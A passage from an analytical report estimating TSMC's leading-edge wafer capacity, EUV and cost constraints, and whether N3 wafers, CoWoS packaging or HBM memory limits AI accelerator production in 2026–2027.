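Only the first of these can help TSMC reach 210,000 N3 wafers a month by mid-2027. Reaching that level would require adding 30,000 wafers a month in about six months. Because a new fab takes several quarters to fill, much of the increase would have to come from converting N5 lines and raising productivity. The Economic Daily News forecast of 200,000–210,000 at some point in 2027 allows for more delay.

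TSMC is ramping five N2 fabs in 2026, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. At a combined 100,000 wafers a month, they would average 20,000 each. Reaching 170,000 would require either an average of 34,000 per fab or additional fabs.

The number of construction projects is a poor guide to future wafer output. According to 张, Wei listed 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six overseas in October. Some of the 13 in Taiwan are packaging plants, and others will serve later nodes. TrendForce, citing supply-chain sources, reports that TSMC should complete its first A14 building before April 2027 but won't begin mass production until the second half of 2028.

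### EUV machines

ASML makes all the world's EUV scanners, so its output could limit TSMC even after the cleanrooms are ready. The number of wafers a month that a set of scanners can support is:

wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

ASML rates its NXE:3800E scanner at 220 wafers an hour, but chipmakers often use a higher dose of light, which slows the scanner down. TSMC doesn't publish how many EUV exposures each process needs. Outside estimates are about 14 for N5, 19 for N3E and 25 for N3B, and N2 probably needs at least as many as N3E.

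A scanner working 600 hours a month supports 4,500 wafers a month at 150 wafers an hour and 20 exposures per wafer, or 2,880 at 120 wafers an hour and 25 exposures. If N2 grows by 65,000 wafers a month during 2026 and N3 by 55,000, TSMC needs between 27 and 42 more scanners.

ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025, and Samsung, Intel and the memory makers also buy them. At the lower estimate, TSMC would leave the other buyers a reasonable share, but at the higher one it would need nearly all of a year's supply. TSMC's actual need is smaller because it is converting N5 lines, which already have EUV scanners. By the exposure estimates above, the scanners that support 10,000 N5 wafers could support about 7,400 N3E wafers.

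A similar calculation for 2027 suggests that adding another 100,000 wafers a month would require 22 to 35 EUV scanners. EUV supply could therefore slow the expansion if several chipmakers speed up at once, but these estimates don't show that it will.

TSMC became slightly more guarded about equipment supply during 2026. In July Huang told analysts that TSMC did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans because it worked with tool suppliers well in advance. In October he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight but again stressed early planning. Both statements can be true if TSMC has already reserved the machines it needs, but those reservations don't guarantee extra machines for a larger expansion.

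ASML is expanding too, but not in time for 2027. An analyst on the July call noted that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC also can't easily turn to High-NA, ASML's newer type of EUV scanner, which prints finer features. Wei plans to adopt it only in 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

### What new capacity costs

TSMC plans to spend $42–51 billion of its 2026 capital budget on advanced processes. The forecasts for N2 and N3 imply about 120,000 added wafers a month, with a plausible range of 100,000–150,000. That works out to roughly $0.3–0.5 billion for every 1,000 wafers a month of added capacity.

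The spending and the capacity in this division are partly for different fabs. TSMC paid a year or more in advance for much of the capacity that opened in 2026, and its 2026 budget also covers buildings and machines that will produce nothing until 2027 or 2028. When spending is growing quickly, this mismatch makes new capacity look more expensive than it is. In 2025 TSMC spent $40.9 billion, about 70% of it on advanced processes. Dividing that 70% by the same 120,000 wafers gives $0.24 billion per 1,000.

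Converted N5 lines need less new equipment, but they also make the gain in total wafers smaller than 120,000. According to VectorShift, whose website summarizes earnings calls, TSMC attributed the July budget increase partly to higher tool prices, so that part of the increase buys no extra wafers.

Individual sites provide a rough check. In December 2022 TSMC put its total investment in Fab 18 in Tainan at more than NT$1.86 trillion, or about $60 billion. Abrams estimated the fab's capacity at 200,000 wafers a month, which gives a cost of $0.3 billion per 1,000 wafers a month. That same month TSMC announced a $40 billion plan for its first two Arizona fabs, with a combined output of 600,000 wafers a year, or $0.8 billion per 1,000 wafers a month. This suggests that the average for Taiwan is too low for fabs in the United States, though the comparison isn't exact because Fab 18 includes older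 N5 lines.

TSMC can afford to expand faster. In the third quarter of 2026 its operations generated about NT$920 billion in cash, about twice the NT$443 billion it spent on capital equipment and buildings. It hasn't given a budget for 2027, but Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, and analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average. If three-quarters of $75–90 billion goes to advanced processes, at $0.3–0.5 billion per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, that spending would pay for 110,000–225,000 more wafers a month. The N2 and N3 forecasts require about 100,000, so money is a weaker limit than buildings or machines.

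### How much will move out of Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, but estimates of its share vary. A 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put Taiwan at 92% of capacity below 10nm in 2019. Their 2024 report, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% in 2022. The 69% figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's assumption that TSMC has 85–95% of capacity at 5nm and below. Idle Samsung lines and the inclusion of 7nm might partly explain the difference.

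TSMC still makes all its N2 and N3 wafers in Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab makes N4 chips, and the second will not begin N3 production until the third quarter of 2027. Two of the four planned N3 fabs are overseas, but TSMC hasn't published their sizes. If each of the four eventually adds 25,000 wafers a month to a base of 180,000, the two overseas fabs would provide 50,000 of the 280,000 total, or 18%.

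The shift could be larger at N2 and beyond. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants. That is an average of at most $25 billion each, enough for about 31,000 wafers a month at the earlier Arizona plan's cost per unit of capacity. In October he said TSMC was considering sites outside Arizona, including Texas. TSMC was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

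In January, TrendForce relayed a report that Arizona would provide roughly 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and beyond. That figure describes a later stage of the Arizona plan, since all five N2 fabs ramping in 2026 are in Taiwan. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarizes the January earnings call, on which TSMC's management said it expected a significant share of future N2 capacity to be in the United States but Taiwan to remain the main base.

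The 2024 industry report projected that Taiwan's share of capacity below 10nm would fall to 47% by 2032, while the US share would rise to 28%. The forecast predates most of TSMC's Arizona commitments, but it depends on Intel and Samsung filling their US fabs. TSMC has given no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, and Wei said the timing would depend on the market. With 13 more fabs also planned in Taiwan, the island will probably still make more than 70% of TSMC's N2-class wafers in 2030.

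## Converting wafers into AI accelerators and finding the scarcest input

Turning a number of wafers into a number of AI accelerators takes one more formula:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

The result is an upper limit, because every accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and time on a CoWoS packaging line.

### How many accelerators a wafer makes

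Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two main dies of about 800 square millimeters, close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm loss at the edge of the wafer, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm and an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing by 800 gives 85 dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim:

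dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the die area. The formula gives 85 − 23 = 62 dies, or 31 pairs before any losses.

Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with larger dies toward the bottom of the range. It puts packaging yields at 95–99% for the older version of CoWoS and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L, the version Blackwell uses. The 90% packaging yield in the table is an assumption for a difficult CoWoS-L product.

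| Case | Die yield | Packaging yield | Two-die accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 90% | 14 |
| Middle | 68% | 95% | 20 |
| High | 85% | 99% | 26 |

Die yield enters the formula only once, even though each accelerator has two dies, because manufacturers test dies before packaging and use only the good ones. If they paired untested dies, both dies would work in only 46% of pairs in the middle case, and a wafer would make 14 accelerators instead of 20.

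Many dies with a defect are still usable, because designers include spare cores and sell dies with the faulty ones disabled. Yield can therefore reach 68% even though, at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the simple yield model leaves only 45% of such large dies free of defects.

### Why SemiAnalysis gets six Rubins from a wafer

Chiam and colleagues published a much lower estimate for Rubin. They expected TSMC to start about 437,000 N3 wafers for smartphone chips in 2026, and calculated that if TSMC gave a quarter of those wafers to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. At 20 Rubins per wafer, the same 109,000 wafers would make 2.2 million Rubins.

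The following explanations for the gap are guesses. Low yield probably isn't the only cause, because it would explain the whole gap only if just one in five possible die pairs became a working GPU. Supporting chips could account for more of it. N3 lines also make the Vera CPU and the NVLink 6 switch chips that go into the same racks as Rubin. If every two GPUs need one CPU and one switch chip, each as large as a GPU die, then two GPUs take six dies instead of four, and a wafer supports 13 GPUs. With the low yields from the table as well, it supports 9.

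Supporting chips and early production problems are better candidates than timing to explain the rest, because they could affect Rubin more than the TPU. Chips are sold about half a year after their wafers are started, so a count of GPUs shipped in 2026 would miss many of the wafers started that year. But the same delay would also lower the TPU figure, which is more than twice as high. Until someone publishes a breakdown, 20 per wafer is a reasonable figure for the GPU dies alone, and 6 to 13 for Rubin with its supporting chips.

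### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Estimates of AI's share of leading-edge wafers range from 10% to 86%, mainly because they cover different chips, nodes and years.

The low figures count only the accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these took about 12% of the world's 3nm and 5nm-class wafers in 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, May 2026) gave a share of about 11% for 2024 and 2025. Its detailed methodology gives about 10% for 2025, up from 7.1% in 2024.

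The 12% and 10% figures both imply that the four designers used roughly 380,000 to 420,000 wafers. The percentages differ because they use supply from different periods. The March estimate of 12% assumed that TSMC made the dies 16 weeks before the accelerators shipped, so it used supply from September 2024 to August 2025, about 3.2–3.5 million wafers. The methodology behind the 10% figure assumes ten weeks and uses supply for calendar 2025, about 3.8 million.

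Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their forecast excludes N5, where phones and other products still take many wafers, and counts host CPUs and networking chips as AI. It still implies a large shift within N3, since Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI.

If TSMC starts about 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, just under 60% of them is about 1.1 million. That is nearly three times Epoch AI's 2025 count for both node families, even though it excludes the N5 wafers used for Blackwell. Wafers for host CPUs, for networking chips and for accelerators that won't ship until 2027 probably account for much of the difference. The low number of Rubins per wafer also suggests this.

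High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This category is broader still, since it includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. The 68% is also a share of revenue across all nodes, so multiplying it by a wafer count would not give the number of AI wafers.

### Comparing logic, packaging and memory

One way to find the scarcest input is to divide AI demand for each input by its total supply. Epoch AI did this for the four designers, measuring CoWoS in wafers and HBM in dollars.

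| Quarter | Share of CoWoS supply | Share of HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First, 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The main limit shifted from packaging to memory over this period. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, while accelerators began to use much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the H200.

A share below 100% can reflect stockpiling rather than leftover supply. In late 2024, Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in December alone. The two highest figures, for CoWoS in early 2025 and HBM in late 2025, are also among the least certain. Epoch AI warns that both estimates depend heavily on assumptions about timing and inventory.

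Logic was a less rigid limit than HBM because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. Logic cost the four designers $7.0 billion in 2025, or 13% of the $52.1 billion they spent on components. If TSMC had charged them 50% more per wafer, their component costs would have risen by less than 7%. They could gain far less HBM by outbidding others, since they were already buying nearly all of it.

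### Wafers or memory in 2026

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues argued that the rush to N3 and the shortage of cleanroom space had made N3 wafers the main limit on AI accelerator production. The packaging shortage was easing, partly because customers could also use Amkor, ASE or Intel. TSMC also had little reason to build packaging lines for dies it couldn't make.

Two months later, Epoch AI still expected memory to be short through 2027. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even EUV machines at SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker. The two analyses partly agree, since Epoch AI expected logic to become a more serious bottleneck and Chiam and colleagues called memory the next biggest constraint.

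The next table compares the inputs by the number of accelerators each could supply, assuming that every accelerator has two 800 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks holding 288 gigabytes in total.

| Input | Rough supply for 2026 | Accelerators it could support |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.1 million | 22 million at 20 per wafer, or 7 million at 6.4 |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.2 million | 15 million |
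| HBM | 4.4 billion gigabytes | 14 million |

The CoWoS row assumes that capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000, a figure from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news story. Each package's two logic dies and eight memory stacks cover almost 2,600 mm², so about 13 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. The HBM figure is based on the demand in SemiAnalysis's model, and that demand may exceed what the memory makers can deliver. Both rows include a 95% packaging yield.

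HBM and packaging run out well before logic if each wafer produces 20 accelerators, but N3 wafers run out first if each produces 6.4. Which input is scarcest therefore depends more on the number of accelerators per wafer than on the differences between capacity forecasts. The table also makes logic look scarcer than it is, because accelerators made on N5 use the same supplies of HBM and CoWoS but don't use N3 wafers.

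The shortages have persisted since then. In June, Wei told reporters that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described all three as still short, though Amazon had obtained more 3nm capacity. The packaging shortage has the clearest prospect of easing, because TSMC plans to double CoWoS capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by 2028.

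The outlook for memory is worse. In October SK Hynix said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its HBM and other memory output was effectively sold out through 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company expects the wider memory shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). These statements may overstate the shortage, because SK Hynix benefits when customers believe memory is scarce, and customers may be asking several suppliers for the same memory.

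Changes to the accelerators themselves are stronger evidence. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering HBM stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor. Several cloud companies were also considering less HBM for their own accelerators. With 8 dies per stack, the same number of memory dies fills 50% more stacks. SK Hynix's managers described this as a way for customers to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Scarcity may not be the only reason, since TrendForce also cited uncertainty about when the newest 12-die stacks would pass testing.

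Shorter stacks would shift some of the pressure back to TSMC. If customers use them to build 50% more accelerators, they also need 50% more logic dies and packages.

HBM is therefore the most likely limit for the industry in late 2026, with N3 wafers close behind. TrendForce expects HBM bit shipments to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. An individual company can face a different limit, depending on its contracts. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, needs more TSMC wafers and is also short of optical parts and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

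### What weaker phone sales would free up

Chiam and colleagues saw smartphones as the most likely source of extra N3 wafers. Phone makers had ordered chips for slight growth in 2026, but expensive memory was raising phone prices, and early signs suggested sales would fall by more than 10%.

Those wafers would add no accelerators if HBM were already the limit. The 0.7 million extra Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, or roughly 5% of 2026 demand. If memory makers have sold everything they can produce, that HBM would have to come from supply meant for other accelerators. TSMC would make more GPU dies, but Nvidia would have to store them until more memory arrived.

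Weaker phone sales would also free ordinary memory, though not HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that a 10% fall in consumer device shipments would release about 11 billion gigabits of it. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same capacity could make roughly 3–4 billion gigabits of HBM, more than the 1.6 billion that the extra Rubins need.

Weaker consumer demand could free capacity for both the logic and the memory, but memory makers would have to convert production lines and add equipment for stacking the dies. They had little reason to do so in March, when server makers wanted more ordinary memory and it was about as profitable as HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to make the conversion worthwhile.

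### Splitting the growth in AI computing power

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubled roughly every nine months. That growth has three parts:

growth in computing power = growth in total wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in computing power per wafer

Epoch AI's wafer estimates provide the first two parts for 2025. Dividing 2.5 by both gives the third.

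| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm and 5nm-class wafers worldwide | 2.50 million | 3.83 million | 1.53-fold |
| Share used for AI accelerators | 7.1% | about 10% | 1.41-fold |
| Computing power per wafer | – | – | 1.16-fold |

The first two rows together mean that AI accelerators used 2.16 times as many wafers in 2025 as in 2024. On a logarithmic scale, more wafers account for nearly half of the growth in computing power, a larger AI share for over a third, and better use of each wafer for about a sixth.

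The last figure is the least certain because it includes the errors in all the others. The 2.5-fold rate is an average since 2024 rather than a measurement for 2025. Nvidia also ended 2025 with about 700,000 unsold H200s. The table counts the wafers used to make them, but sales figures don't include their computing power.

A small gain per wafer is still plausible. Raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), but recent chips have also used more silicon. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of the H100, but the B200 has two large dies to the H100's one. Both chips use N5-family processes. Computing power per die therefore rose only about 14%.

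Accelerators made on N3 may bring a larger gain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the combined computing power. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than a quarter earlier, though some of that gain may again come from larger chips.

AI's growing share of wafers can't contribute this much for long. If SemiAnalysis's forecast is right, AI's share of N3 will grow by almost half from 2026 to 2027. After that it could rise by at most another 16%, even if TSMC made no phone or PC chips on N3. AI companies would then depend on new fabs, a move to N2 and more efficient designs. Each gigabyte of memory will also have to support about 1.6 times as much computing power if HBM shipments grow by 50–60% in 2027 while computing power grows 2.5-fold.
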